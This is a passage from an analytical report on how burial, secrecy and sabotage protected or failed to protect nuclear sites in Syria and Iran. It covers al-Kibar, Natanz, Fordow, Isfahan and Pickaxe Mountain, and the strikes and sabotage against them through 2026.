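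The strike may have mattered even more once Syria's civil war began in March 2011. A reactor that started in late 2007 could have produced more than 20 kilograms of plutonium by then, enough for several bombs after reprocessing. Even if Syria had never separated any of the plutonium, the Islamic State might have captured a reactor full of highly radioactive fuel.

The leftover material was still a problem years later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances of a storage place called "Site 99" to keep anyone from reaching the nuclear material inside. This was a small functional defeat. Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb it again, but an American official said Israel was never on the verge of doing so. The United States instead arranged for Syria to bring in the IAEA.

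### Until someone finds it

Secrecy protected the reactor from attack for about six years. But Syria needed to keep it secret until it had a weapon, which would have required running the reactor for at least a year and then separating the plutonium. If a project had a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, it would have about a 53 percent chance of staying secret for six years and a 39 percent chance of staying secret for nine.

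Iraq's hidden sites survived better in 1991 because there were many of them. Al-Kibar was one large building in an empty desert, and once Israel had photographs of the inside, one raid was enough to destroy it.

Syria apparently did not know that Israel had those photographs, so in the six months before the raid it had no particular reason to bring in air defenses, or to invite inspectors in the hope of heading off an attack.

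## Natanz: shallow burial, sabotage and repeated bombing

Iran secretly built its main enrichment plant partly underground at Natanz, about 250 kilometers south of Tehran. The plant became public in 2002, before it had enriched any uranium, but Israel and the United States did not bomb it until June 2025. In the meantime, saboteurs damaged it several times without having to break through its roof.

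### What Iran buried

By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 18,400 centrifuges in the underground halls and about 700 in a mostly above-ground pilot plant, according to Albright and Faragasso in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*. The halls mainly made uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. In the pilot plant, engineers tested new centrifuge models and enriched uranium to 60 percent. Iran therefore did its most sensitive work at Natanz in one of the easiest buildings to bomb. But the halls did more of the total enrichment work, because most of that work is done at low concentrations.

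The halls also depended on equipment at the surface. A substation and a power building supplied their electricity, with backup generators, and outdoor chillers cooled them. Workers used two entrances, and vehicles had a single ramp. Until 2020, engineers assembled centrifuges in a hall above ground.

Sources disagree about how deep the halls are: Nuclear Engineering International (2026), a trade magazine, gives a depth of up to eight meters, while Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, gives 8 to 40 meters. The difference matters because the National Research Council calls a structure deep once it has 20 meters of cover. The lower figure looks more likely because satellite images of the halls under construction, used in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso), suggest that builders dug a pit, put up the halls inside it and covered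 them. This is a practical way to make room for thousands of centrifuges, but it leaves them under concrete and loose fill instead of solid rock.

### Exposure without a deadline

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about the Natanz site. The rules that then applied to Iran normally required it to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could argue that it had not yet been obliged to declare the site. It allowed inspectors to visit in 2003 and began enriching uranium in the underground halls in 2007.

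Israel had bombed the Osirak and al-Kibar reactors shortly before they could start, but a centrifuge plant, unlike a reactor, does not become much more dangerous to bomb once it is running. Israel and the United States could therefore keep trying sanctions, talks and sabotage without losing the option of a strike, as long as Iran did not make the site much harder to hit.

### Sabotage

The first known attack to do serious damage at Natanz used Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Explosions followed in 2020 and 2021. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the 2020 explosion to Israeli sabotage and dates it to August, but CSIS dates it to July, as do Albright and Faragasso. Albright and Faragasso also describe a drone strike on Karaj, a site elsewhere in Iran that made centrifuge parts.

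| Attack | Damage | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges | About a year |
| Explosion, July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly hall above ground | Replacement unfinished after five years |
| Explosion and power cut, April 2021 | "Significant damage" to centrifuges underground | At least nine months, by officials' early estimate |
| Drone strike on Karaj, June 2021 | Workshop for centrifuge parts | About seven months or less |

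The recovery times are rough estimates. The one for Stuxnet is based on inspectors' counts of the machines enriching uranium, which fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010 and passed 5,000 a year later. The nine-month estimate for the 2021 explosion came from intelligence officials who spoke to The New York Times within a day of it, before anyone could have surveyed the damage properly. The limit for Karaj is the date by which the IAEA reported that Iran had moved the work to Isfahan.

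The 2020 explosion shows that the time needed to replace a building can be a misleading guide to how long an attack disrupts the work done there. Iran decided to put the new assembly hall inside a nearby mountain, and the hall was still not operating in November 2025. Yet Iran went on installing new centrifuges at Natanz, so it must have assembled them somewhere else.

Iran responded to the 2021 explosion by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and started doing so in the pilot plant within a week. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material by June 2025. Iran might eventually have taken this step without the explosion, but the attack, which reduced the plant's output for some months, also gave it an occasion to move much closer to weapons-grade uranium.

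These delays were short, but sabotage can still be worthwhile. If a year of delay is again worth 10 units to the attacker, nine months are worth 7.5. An attacker who expects an open strike to bring it 30 units of harm would not bomb for that gain, but might well approve a covert operation that Iran could not easily prove and that was unlikely to start a war.

Saboteurs may have chosen these methods partly because the halls were underground. Stuxnet damaged the buried machines without bombing, and the 2021 attack damaged them through the power supply. But burial doesn't fully explain the choice, because saboteurs had also targeted Osirak, which stood in the open.

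### June 2025

Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025. According to the IAEA, the first day's strikes destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant, the substation, the main power building and the backup generators. Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can damage them. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told its board on June 16 that the underground centrifuges might have been damaged this way, but that he had seen no sign of a physical attack on the halls, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*.

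The agency soon revised this assessment. A satellite image from June 14 showed two or three small craters above the halls, and Albright and Faragasso attribute the craters to bombs designed to explode underground. The IAEA then concluded that Israel had apparently used such bombs against the main hall on the first day. Israeli officials were unsure how much damage the bombs had done.

The United States attacked the halls on June 22 with the GBU-57, its largest bunker-busting bomb. The Pentagon reported dropping at least two at Natanz, although the Council on Foreign Relations counts one. Albright and Faragasso suggest that the second bomb may have followed the first through the same hole, which would explain the single large crater. Albright and colleagues later compared the hole's position with images taken during construction and found that it was directly above a hall containing centrifuges.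 The IAEA also reported signs of direct impacts on the halls.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) estimated that the June attacks had destroyed or disabled almost 22,000 centrifuges at three sites, about 19,100 of them (87 percent) at Natanz. The United States dropped two GBU-57s on Natanz, a full load for one B-2, and twelve on Fordow the same day. The earth over Natanz therefore added little to the effort of a raid the United States was flying anyway.

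The bombing released little outside the site. Iran told the IAEA that radiation levels beyond Natanz had not risen, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*. Inside the halls, broken centrifuges may have released uranium compounds and hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. The earth over the halls would have kept these substances from reaching nearby towns, but it would also have trapped them where Iranian crews had to work.

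Iran had repaired none of the destroyed buildings by November 2025. Workers had filled and capped the bomb hole, but Albright and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had entered the halls. Around the start of September, workers had also dispersed at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack, since they are hard to replace. The plant could not run without cooling, so moving the chillers showed that it was not operating.

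### The entrances, March 2026

On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported activity at Natanz that it could not explain without visiting the site, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day.

Between March 1 and the morning of March 2, another attack on Natanz destroyed two buildings over the personnel entrances to the halls and a third over the vehicle ramp, according to Khaleej Times' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). Albright could not tell which country had carried it out. Grossi told his board on March 2 that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear installation, and Iran's envoy contradicted him minutes later. The next day, the IAEA confirmed the damage to the entrances but detected no further damage to the plant itself, according to Reuters' *IAEA confirms entrances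 to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026).

This was an attempt at functional defeat, but the plant was already out of action. Albright's institute thought the attackers might have believed that the halls still held "recoverable centrifuges," which would be harder to bring out with the ramp blocked. Only a small share would have to survive to matter. Habib estimated that 1,000 centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and the halls held about 18 times that many. Many of Iran's machines were older models that would probably have produced less than Habib assumed, but Iran would need fewer if it started with uranium it had already enriched.

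Iran told the IAEA of further attacks on March 12 and 21. Israel denied striking the area on March 21, and Israeli media reported that the United States had used bunker-busting bombs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) mentions damage to more non-nuclear buildings after these attacks, but no new damage to the halls. If the Israeli reports are right, the bombs may have hit something else, or the satellite images may not have shown their effects.

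Russia's foreign ministry pointed out that Natanz had come under attack again despite claims that the June 2025 raids had completely destroyed Iran's nuclear program. The new attacks suggest someone doubted those claims, but they do not prove the plant could have worked again, because an attacker might also bomb a ruined plant to stop its owner from salvaging equipment.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images from June and July 2026 showed no restoration work at Natanz, although Iran was repairing other sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by November Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the plants bombed in 2025. The IAEA also cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran has elsewhere, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access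 to the workshops that make them. Natanz is almost certainly not enriching uranium, but nobody outside Iran knows how many of the centrifuges there Iran could still use.

### What a few meters bought

Iran enriched uranium in the halls at Natanz for 18 years. By June 2025 it had nearly 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, and it had done much of the enrichment there. Bombing the plant could not undo that work, although it may have buried some of the material.

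The earth over the main halls probably only partly explains why nobody bombed Natanz before 2025. The pilot plant and the power supply were exposed the whole time, and nobody bombed them either. An attacker might have thought these buildings were not worth a war if the main halls would survive. But the 2021 explosion showed that cutting the power could disable many of the buried centrifuges for months. By June 2025 at the latest, Israel also had bombs that could apparently reach the halls without American help.

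Other things must also have held attackers back. Iran could retaliate with missiles and through allied armed groups in the region, much as Pakistan could threaten Trombay. A nuclear agreement limited enrichment at Natanz from 2016, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, which made an open attack less dangerous. These changes explain the timing of the 2025 attack better than any change in the depth of the halls.

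Burial made it harder for the attackers to know whether they had succeeded. On June 13 bombing wrecked the surface part of the pilot plant, and satellites could confirm the damage. The attackers also attacked the underground halls that day and again on June 22, and they returned in March 2026 to block the way in. Uncertainty about the damage underground may have preserved some of Iran's centrifuges, but it also gave the attackers a reason to come back.

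## Fordow: a deeply buried plant bombed in 2025

Iran built its second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom. The plant held far fewer centrifuges than Natanz and lay much deeper. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, and nobody bombed it for nearly sixteen years. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, it had no conventional bomb that could reach Fordow's halls, so the plant stayed intact until the United States joined the attack and bombed it.

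### A backup plant or a bomb plant

In October 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had set up "contingency centers" for various organizations because of growing threats of attack. Natanz was one of the threatened targets, so Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had asked for one of the centers to keep enriching uranium if Natanz was bombed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), Iran said that the organization received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and began building the plant then.

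Albright and Faragasso trace the site to the Amad Plan, Iran's secret nuclear weapons program, whose drawings of the plant Israel later captured. They write that Amad started the project in the early 2000s, under the code name Al Ghadir, to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapons-grade uranium. Iran shut Amad down in 2003 but kept building the plant. On an early visit, inspectors reported pipework that suited weapons-grade production. By their next visit, the Iranians had removed it, saying the ceiling needed repainting. They were also cutting a bigger slot in the rock for the larger feed containers that low enrichment requires. The drawings and the pipework are strong evidence that Fordow began as a weapons project. Iran also feared an attack on Natanz, which probably gave it another reason to keep the site.

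The plant was also too small to be much use for nuclear power, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Around 4,000 centrifuges of the same type at Natanz had made 924 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in just under a year. At that rate Fordow would have made about 700 kilograms a year, containing less than 500 kilograms of uranium. A large power reactor needs about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, so Fordow would have taken about 40 years to produce one year's supply.

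Experts disagreed about whether Fordow was big enough for weapons production. Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, writes in the Washington Institute's *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant* that it could have supported weapons production within a year. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* recounts a 2009 analysis that found it poorly suited to either a commercial or a military role on its own. The analysts also thought it was too small to be a useful backup for Natanz or to deter an attack there, and inferred that Iran was probably planning more such sites. Under the Amad design, most of the enrichment work would already have taken place at Natanz, which would explain Fordow's small size.

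### What exposure did to Iran's credibility

Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on September 21, 2009, possibly because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies knew about it. Construction was well advanced, but there were no centrifuges inside yet. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced the discovery together. President Barack Obama said that the plant's size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program," according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Nicolas Sarkozy called for sanctions if Iran had not changed course by December, and Gordon Brown spoke of "serial deception." They objected to the plant's secrecy and design, and none of them mentioned that it was inside a mountain.

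Whether Iran had broken its reporting rules depended partly on when it decided to build Fordow. In 2003 it had agreed to tell the IAEA about any new plant as soon as it decided to build one. It stopped applying this rule in March 2007, although the IAEA held that the rule was still binding. Iran said it chose the site a few months later, but satellite images showed construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Iran could reply that workers were digging a general-purpose shelter at the time, so the images alone do not show when it decided to build the plant.

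The IAEA said the late declaration had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants. In November its board urged Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and history, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reported. Iran faced pressure and demands for inspection after the plant was exposed, but it was not attacked at the time.

### The years when Israel might have struck

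In 2011 and 2012, the argument for striking Iran before it finished Fordow was that Israeli bombs, unlike American ones, could not destroy the plant. Once Iran had enough centrifuges inside the mountain, it would enter what Barak called the "zone of immunity," and Israel would have to rely on an American president to stop it. Israel did not strike, and by early 2012 Fordow was enriching uranium.

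Governments then negotiated over the plant. The 2015 nuclear deal barred enrichment at Fordow for 15 years and required Iran to turn it into a research center, where Iran could keep about 1,000 of its older centrifuges. Iran stopped enriching there, but the deal left the halls in place, so Iran could return quickly if the deal failed. In November 2019, after the United States had left the deal, Iran began preparing to enrich at Fordow again.

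Fordow soon became the most worrying plant in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, ten of the 16 cascades installed by May 2025 used IR-6 centrifuges, which are much more advanced than the original machines. Iran used the plant to make uranium enriched to 60 percent. Nephew estimated that Fordow could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in five or six days.

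Israel had no good way to destroy Fordow. Israel's largest known bunker-busting bombs weigh 2,000 pounds, according to *Does Israel Need to Strike Fordow?*, an article by Blaise Misztal and Jonathan Ruhe for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. These bombs can get through an estimated ten feet or more of concrete, or dozens of feet of soil, when dropped one after another. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility* adds the GBU-28, another bomb that Israel's F-15s can carry, but also concludes that Israel could not reach the plant's underground halls.

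Israel had other options, such as bombing the entrances and ventilation, cutting the power or sending in commandos. According to CSIS, officials in the Obama administration had heard a briefing on a plan for commandos to land by helicopter, fight their way in and blow the plant up. Israeli commandos raided an underground missile factory in Syria in 2024, but Fordow was much farther away, and Iranian ground troops would presumably have defended it.

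Bombing the entrances shut would have been safer, but the effect would not have lasted. About three months before the war, Dolzikova and Bronk wrote in *The Challenges Involved in Military Strikes Against Iran's Nuclear Programme* that they expected Iran to start digging its way back in almost at once, which would force Israel to keep bombing. CSIS thought sabotage was underrated because it might disable the plant without drawing in the United States.

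### June 2025

Israel bombed Natanz, Isfahan and other nuclear sites from June 13, 2025, but left Fordow almost untouched for more than eight days. The IAEA saw no damage there on June 16, despite some reports that Israel had dropped bunker-busting bombs on it. Misztal and Ruhe cite reports that Israel asked the United States to attack Fordow with its GBU-57s. Nephew drew the same conclusion because Israel had not struck Fordow in the first four days.

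Iran used the delay to cap the ventilation shafts with concrete and backfill the tunnel entrances with soil. Satellites photographed a line of trucks outside one entrance. Many observers thought Iran was moving uranium or equipment out, but Albright and Faragasso suggest that it may have been bringing valuable items in because it thought the mountain was safe.

American B-2 bombers reached Fordow at about 2:15 a.m. on June 22. Fighters flew ahead to look for Iranian aircraft and missile batteries, and the Americans used decoys to mislead the defenders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*. Six B-2s dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow. Israel struck the area again the following night, apparently to block access to the plant. President Trump announced a ceasefire on June 23.

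CSIS estimated the entire American stock of these bombs at about 20, so the fourteen dropped on Fordow and Natanz would have used about 70 percent of it in one night.

### How the bombs got in

Nobody has published an exact depth for the halls. CSIS gives about 80 meters, Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) some 300 feet (91 meters), and Dolzikova and Bronk 80 to 100 meters. Grossi, the IAEA's head, who has been inside, said the most sensitive parts were half a mile underground. He also described going down a spiral tunnel, so he may have meant the length of the route.

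The GBU-57 can reportedly penetrate about 60 meters, which would leave a single bomb 20 to 40 meters short of the halls. The gap might be larger, because penetration depends on the material. Dolzikova and Bronk explain that a bomb that can go through tens of meters of packed earth may get through only a few meters of ordinary concrete. They thought even GBU-57s would probably have to hit the same spot several times, each starting from the bottom of the hole left by the last.

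American planners used the ventilation shafts as a shorter way through the rock. In the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's transcript *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), General Caine says they aimed six bombs at each of two points. The first bomb at each point was to knock the concrete cap off the shaft, the next four were to go down it at more than 1,000 feet per second and explode in the plant, and the sixth was a spare in case one of the others failed.

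At that speed a bomb would fall 90 meters in about a third of a second. Planners gave each bomb its own angle, heading and fuze delay, since a bomb that exploded a fraction of a second early would have gone off in the shaft. A spare bomb for each shaft also improved the chance of success. For example, if each bomb had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, and each shaft needed five successes, the chance of success at both shafts would be about 35 percent with five bombs per shaft and about 78 percent with six.

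Caine said most of the damage would have come from blast and pressure tearing through the open tunnels, so the bombs did not have to hit the centrifuges. Albright and Faragasso reached a similar conclusion by laying the captured drawings over satellite images. They found that one group of bombs had struck a ventilation structure connected to a central hallway, which led to the two main halls. The other group had struck above the south end of the centrifuge hall, on the far side of the ridge, where a service structure had been visible briefly in late 2009 before the builders covered it with earth. The hall's long walls would have carried the blast along its whole length.

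Iran's builders had therefore exposed a weak point during construction, and satellites photographed it sixteen years before the raid. Caine said that an American officer, soon joined by a colleague, had studied the site since 2009, including its geology, its vents and the material Iran removed. He said they realized that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it, so they helped industry develop the GBU-57. According to CSIS, the bomb was meant more broadly to keep other countries from relying on deep burial.

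Satellite images after the raid showed six holes, in two groups of three, so some bombs must have followed others through the same hole, as the planners intended. But no one can tell from the holes how many bombs exploded in the halls. Caine said that all the bombs had gone where planners intended and exploded. He also said that the military leaves damage assessment to the intelligence agencies, and that his description of the damage inside relied on modeling. ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show 'severe damage' to Fordow, but experts disagree* quotes Albright telling reporters that the bombs had "just punched through," but other experts were less certain.

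### Months, years or many years

The argument over how far the strikes had set Iran back began within days. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only a few months. The agency had low confidence in this judgment. The U.S. Air Force's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* described a setback of years, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years." In early July, a Pentagon spokesman estimated one to two years.

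Slattery, Landay and Banco reported in May 2026 that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. Middle East Eye gave the figures for before and after the June 2025 strikes.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Program set back a few months |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | Program set back one to two years |
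| US Air Force | June 2025 | Program set back by years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Program set back many years |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | Time to build a weapon up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

The last estimate implies a delay of three to nine months, which is closest to the estimate the White House rejected in June 2025.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure the time Iran needs to rebuild its program or the time it needs to build one bomb. Replacing some 22,000 centrifuges and the factories that made them could take many years. But the Arms Control Association has estimated that about 100 advanced centrifuges could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, if Iran could reach its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. Iran could therefore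 be years from rebuilding its old program but less than a year from a bomb. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, gave roughly this estimate in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*.

The intelligence estimates also assume that Iran decides to build a weapon and can reach its uranium without anyone stopping it, so they do not predict when it will have one. The longest estimates came from people who had ordered or carried out the strikes, and the shortest came from a leaked preliminary assessment.

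These estimates cover the whole program, and there is less disagreement about Fordow itself. In September 2025 the IAEA expected that the plant had "suffered very significant damage," as Albright and colleagues reported. In July Iran had built roads to the points where the bombs went in and covered the craters with soil, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update*. A crane stood briefly near one of the shafts. By November 2025 the machinery was gone and soil still filled the tunnel entrances. Iran would have to repair or rebuild the ventilation before it could use the plant again.

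Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid 2026). She also wrote that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment program. She was testifying during a second war, which Trump had started partly to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Her account is compatible with that reason for the war only if the danger lay mainly in Iran's remaining uranium, its knowledge or a hidden plant.

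The attackers do not seem to have bombed the plant again in 2026, though strikes nearby hit air defenses and a research center. Fordow's entrances were already blocked by the 2025 bombing and by soil that Iran had put in them, so there was less to gain from another raid there than from one at Natanz.

In May 2026 Iran placed earth mounds and rocks on the roads to the entrances. These obstacles force vehicles to make sharp turns, apparently to slow anyone driving in or out, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?*. Iran may fear a ground raid to seize uranium. As much as 80 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent may be inside, nearly enough for two bombs, although nobody has confirmed this. The entrances were still covered in late June. Inspectors are still shut out, so outsiders have to judge the state of the halls from satellite images.

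### What the depth did for Iran

Fordow's depth almost certainly kept Israel from bombing it. Israel was already at war, was flying freely over much of Iran, and badly wanted the plant destroyed, but it bombed easier targets instead and reportedly asked for American help.

It is much harder to argue that Fordow's depth prevented an attack in the sixteen years before that, because nobody bombed Natanz in those years either, although it was much easier to hit. Fordow may have protected Natanz a little, as Iran said it was meant to, because bombing Natanz alone would have left Iran with a working plant. But in June 2025 Israel bombed Natanz while Trump was still deciding whether to attack Fordow. The nuclear deal also gave other governments much less reason to attack for about four of the sixteen years.

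Caine's account is unusually good evidence that Fordow's depth delayed an American attack, since it describes people working for years on how to get a bomb through the rock. But the US Air Force began receiving GBU-57s in 2011, so the lack of a suitable bomb can explain only the first part of the delay, even allowing for later improvements. After that, American presidents had the bomb and chose not to use it. By June 2025 a strike had become more valuable because Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent, and less dangerous because Iran's defenses had weakened.

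There is some evidence that Fordow's depth also raised suspicion of Iran. Caine said the officers who studied the plant knew from the start what it was for, because nobody would build such a bunker "for any peaceful purpose." That goes too far, since Iran could also have dug because it feared Israeli bombing. The captured drawings are much stronger evidence of Iran's intentions than the depth is, and in 2009 the three Western leaders made their case against the plant without mentioning the mountain.

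The plant's survival under Israeli bombing was probably a stronger reason for the United States to attack. Nephew argued during the war that it would be "highly risky" for Israel to stop with Fordow intact, because Iran could make weapons-grade uranium there, perhaps with material from the bombed sites. Misztal and Ruhe thought an attack on Fordow could wait, because Israel had cut it off by wrecking the plants that supplied it with uranium gas and turned its product into metal.

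Misztal and Ruhe were right that Fordow alone could not support a large program. But Iran already had uranium enriched to 60 percent in gas form and needed no conversion plant to enrich it further. It would still have needed somewhere to turn the product into metal, though a small workshop might have been enough for one or two bombs. Fordow was therefore a more urgent target than Misztal and Ruhe allowed, and this probably influenced the US decision to attack. The United States also bombed Natanz and Isfahan, so it might have joined the war even without Fordow. But if Fordow had been as shallow as Natanz, Israel could have attacked it on the first day and would have needed American help much less.

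Fordow's depth protected Iran's most sensitive plant from Israel, leaving the United States as the only country that could destroy it with conventional bombs. Depth still gave Iran some protection from the United States. If the Americans had about 20 GBU-57s before the raid, only about six were left afterward, half as many as they had used on Fordow, so they could not have repeated the attack on another deep site until they had more. Dolzikova and Bronk had warned before the war that strikes would give Iran a stronger reason to rebuild deeper.

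## Isfahan's tunnels and Pickaxe Mountain: deeper sites after the 2025 strikes

Fordow may not have been Iran's best-protected site. Iran also had storage tunnels under a mountain at Isfahan and was digging a new complex near Natanz that outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain. In June 2025 the United States struck the Isfahan tunnels only at their entrances and did not strike Pickaxe Mountain. A second war began in February 2026. By late November there was no report of an air strike on Pickaxe Mountain, although President Trump had threatened one several times.

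### Why only the entrances

At Isfahan, Iran made the uranium gas that centrifuges use and could turn enriched uranium into metal. The plants for this work were above ground, and the June 2025 strikes destroyed them. Iran had also dug tunnels nearby in about 2005. Albright and colleagues write that Iran originally told the IAEA the tunnels would hold sensitive materials and equipment in case of attack.

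On the night of the Fordow raid, the United States fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan's tunnel entrances. General Caine reportedly told Congress that the storage area was too deep even for the GBU-57, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026). It adds that planners may also have worried that blowing up enough uranium enriched to 60 percent could start a fission reaction, though this is unlikely. The supply of bombs may have mattered too, since the raids on Fordow and Natanz used most of the GBU-57s.

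This was another attempt at functional defeat, but its effect didn't last long. Iran probably regained some access to the northern entrance within about a week. It then closed that entrance for several weeks to rebuild it, and by November 2025 vehicles were using it often. Iran had also cleared much of the soil from the middle entrance, but the southern one was still blocked.

The missiles may have done more damage inside. Albright and colleagues thought the missiles might have carried a newer warhead designed to penetrate hard targets, and asked the Pentagon about it, but got no answer. The tunnels may also have contained an unfinished enrichment plant. Iran had told the IAEA about a new plant just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. Five months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

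### Barriers in the road

At the northern entrance, Iranian crews built two bulwarks beside the portal and sprayed concrete on the slope above it. They then placed two barriers in front. One widens from about 1.5 to 4 meters, and the other, farther up the road, is about 4 meters thick. Together they block the straight path that a cruise missile would need to fly into the tunnel. Vehicles have to take a curved route around a support building, which would also slow a ground raid.

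The barriers drew attention to the entrance. Albright and colleagues concluded from the work that the tunnels were probably the best candidate to hold "something of extremely high value," perhaps the uranium or the new enrichment plant.

### The missing uranium

Before the June 2025 war, Iran stored nearly all of its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as gas, in canisters about the size of a scuba tank. In March 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the agency thought a little over 200 kilograms were underground at Isfahan, enough for about five warheads after further enrichment. If that is right and another 80 kilograms are at Fordow, the remaining 160 or so, enough for four more warheads, were somewhere else or destroyed. Grossi suggested that some might still be at Natanz.

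Iran had time to move the canisters. Before the war it told the IAEA it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material if attacked, and on June 16, 2025, it reported that it had done so. In November 2025 the agency still believed the uranium had not left the three sites, but Iran could have moved it within them. Albright and colleagues point to a June 18 satellite photograph of a truck leaving an older tunnel complex beside Pickaxe Mountain. Iran has since covered that complex's entrances with concrete, soil and rock. The uranium might be there, but one photograph of a truck is weak evidence.

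Inspectors could settle much of this, but Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran canceled an agreement on restarting inspections there after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable," according to PBS. In September, Grossi told the board that the agency had lost track of the uranium more than a year earlier, The Jerusalem Post reported.

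American officials have relied on surveillance instead. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that US intelligence agencies thought Iran could reach the Isfahan uranium through a small opening, but were highly confident that they would see any attempt to move it. If the agencies are right, the United States can leave the uranium there for now.

Trump also suggested sending troops to seize Iran's highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association warned that the troops might have to dig out toxic uranium gas at several sites while under attack. Even if they succeeded, Iran would probably keep its less enriched uranium and some centrifuges. A deal to ship the uranium abroad would be safer. But in November 2026 the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that it would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't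 Leave Country*.

### The new halls at Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about two kilometers south of Natanz. Iran began digging there in 2020 to replace the centrifuge assembly hall that saboteurs had wrecked that July. The new hall was meant to assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. Albright and colleagues judged the tunnels large enough for an enrichment plant. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* suggests that Iran might also move weapons-related work there, such as turning uranium into metal.

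Pickaxe Mountain was unfinished in June 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, suggest that this could be a key reason nobody bombed it. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, also says it was empty or nearly so and its purpose was still unclear. An attacker would have gained little from using scarce bombs on it.

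Iran kept building after that war. CSIS thought the pace of work had increased by September 2025, but Albright and colleagues saw no acceleration or expansion. There is less doubt that work sped up in 2026. In February, as Iran waited for another attack, satellite images showed a rush to protect the site, according to The Jerusalem Post. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, but they do not appear to have struck Pickaxe Mountain.

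CSIS found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year. It compared six years of satellite radar images, in which undisturbed desert looks dark and hard surfaces look bright. From January 2026 the radar picked up heavy use of every road at once, while optical images showed less freshly exposed soil. CSIS inferred that Iran had mostly finished digging and was probably building inside the tunnels. Crews were also paving roads and reinforcing the entrances.

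The work continued after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on June 17, 2026. In it, Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program." Iran could argue that a site under construction was part of the status quo. The war resumed on July 7, mainly over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

### How deep are the tunnels?

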